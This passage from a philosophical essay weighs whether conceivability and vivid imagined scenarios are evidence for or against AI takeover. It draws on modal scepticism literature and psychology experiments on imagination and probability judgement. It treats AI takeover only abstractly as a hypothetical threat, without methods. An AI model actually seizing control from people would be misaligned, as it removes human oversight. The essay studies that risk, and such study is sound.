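It is less obvious that van Inwagen would also discount the sceptic's failure to imagine a machine with desires. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri point out that he says we can't know whether such remote things are possible, but discusses only how we might learn that they are possible, not how we might learn that they are impossible. A sceptic who could prove that such a machine is impossible could therefore ignore his argument. But if nobody can imagine remote things in enough detail, people will fail to imagine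 them whether or not they are possible, so the failure isn't evidence that they are impossible.

Hawke (2011) defends van Inwagen's argument in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, but Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that it assumes there are possible worlds, meaning complete ways that everything could be. They compare this to assuming that time consists of instants. Every stretch of time might divide into shorter stretches without ever reaching an instant, and possibilities might likewise divide into more specific ones without ever reaching a complete world. They also see no reason why, even if there are possible worlds, we would have to learn about a whole world to know that one thing is possible.

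Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri also consider a different argument for van Inwagen's conclusion. According to this argument, natural selection made our ancestors good at judging situations close to real life, such as whether they could jump a stream, but there was no selection pressure to judge remote ones well. They answer that the same reasoning would make us distrust arithmetic with very large prime numbers, which were no use to our ancestors either. This is a good answer for arithmetic, where we can check the results in several ways, but it is less reassuring about machine minds, because nobody can check those judgements. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri end up defending a weaker thesis than van Inwagen's, but they think it is enough to support his advice about philosophical arguments.

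Beverley argues in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that van Inwagen hasn't adequately justified the line he draws between basic claims and remote ones. AI shows how hard that line is to draw. In Descartes's time, the claim that a machine could hold a conversation was about as remote as a claim could be, but millions of people now know it is true because they have talked to one. Beverley also objects that van Inwagen treats people as justified in believing only what they know. This matters for AI because people deciding how carefully to test a new system can't wait for knowledge. They need a reasonable estimate, which weak evidence can improve.

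The equal discount therefore seems right for the parts of each argument furthest from experience, such as what a superintelligent machine would feel or how it would defeat an army. But it needn't be permanent. Physicists might one day learn enough about iron to say whether it could be transparent, and researchers can already study some of the abilities a takeover would require.

### The case for a heavier discount on inconceivability

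The claim that takeover is impossible is much stronger than the claim that it is possible, because it rules out every way takeover could happen, while the claim of possibility requires only one. Steffensen reports that Gregory thinks beliefs about impossibility should be harder to justify for this reason. By this standard, a sceptic's argument that takeover can't happen because they can't conceive of it deserves a heavier discount than an argument that it could happen because someone can conceive of it.

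A strong claim can still be secure if one known fact supports it, as conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine. But nobody has found a fact that rules out takeover. The facts sceptics usually mention, such as that computers need electricity or that programs didn't evolve, make some routes harder or remove some motives, but they don't rule out the rest. So the heavier discount is fair when someone concludes that takeover is impossible because he can't conceive of it. It doesn't apply if he says only that takeover is unlikely, which is a much weaker claim and all that many sceptics need.

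### The case for a heavier discount on imagined disasters

A vivid story can make an event seem more probable without adding any evidence. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. The students who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter as more likely to win than the other students did.

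In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match. But what they imagined made no difference to how many games they predicted the team would win. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined. Their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it, which suggests that people don't need an explanation of an event for it to seem more likely. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

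*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes similar results from earlier research. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later.

Most people have seen several films in which machines turn on their makers, and some researchers imagine such disasters as part of their work. If a few minutes of imagining can shift someone's expectations about an election, years of it could plausibly shift their expectations about AI. This is a good reason to discount a confident forecast of takeover that is supported by little more than a gripping story.

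But difficulty in imagining something can mislead people too. Sherman and colleagues found that imagining a disease could raise people's estimate of their chance of catching it if the disease was easy to imagine, and lower it if the disease was hard to imagine. A sceptic who tries to picture a takeover, finds it difficult and concludes that it is very unlikely may be making this mistake. The psychology therefore supports discounting anyone's sense of how likely takeover is, if that sense comes from how easy or hard it was to imagine.

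Imagining an outcome can also move someone's estimate closer to the truth. Carter won the election, so the students who had imagined his victory had the better forecast, though only by luck. Sometimes imagining corrects a real oversight. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments with mock jurors in a murder case, where the defendant claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. The results suggested that the jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. In a city of five million, about five people should match a one-in-a-million profile, and a juror who hasn't thought of the other four has overlooked something important.

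Each detail added to a takeover story makes it easier to picture but can't make it more probable, because one more thing then has to be true. If a story has five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, even though every step seems likely. If each step has a probability of only 0.3, the whole story has a probability of about 0.002.

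However, a sceptic can't use this arithmetic to dismiss takeover in general, because some other route might be likely even if the paperclip story is extremely improbable. Several improbable routes can also add up. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.02, the probability of at least one happening would be about 0.18. A scenario's detail is a reason to discount it, but its implausibility is only a weak reason to discount other scenarios.

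### What each side has to show

The two sides need different conclusions, so the same discount can weaken one side's case more than the other's. Someone who wants to reassure people has to show that takeover is impossible or that its probability is low. A proof like the one Searle claimed would be enough if it applied to everything a takeover requires, but his applies only to understanding. A low probability is easier to defend, though how low it has to be depends on what is at stake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a wing on each flight would be enough to ground a plane. If takeover meant the death of all eight billion people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it would amount to 800,000 expected deaths.

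Someone who warns of AI takeover needs evidence that it is likely enough to worry about, and that the proposed precautions would reduce the danger enough to justify their drawbacks. Showing that takeover is possible isn't enough. A large asteroid could hit London tonight, but that possibility doesn't justify evacuating the city. Appealing to high stakes isn't enough either. If high stakes justified action at any probability, we would have to guard against every catastrophe anyone could describe, including one that happens because people were too frightened of AI to build a machine that could have prevented it.

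Discounting imagination therefore most weakens arguments that rest on nothing else. Being unable to imagine how an AI takeover could happen is, by itself, almost no reason to believe that it is impossible, just as a detailed scenario is almost no reason to believe that it is likely. If a company wants to let an AI agent run part of a power grid, its engineers should be able to say what the agent did in tests where it had access to the controls. Critics who want to stop them should be able to say which test result would worry them and why they would expect to see it on a real grid.
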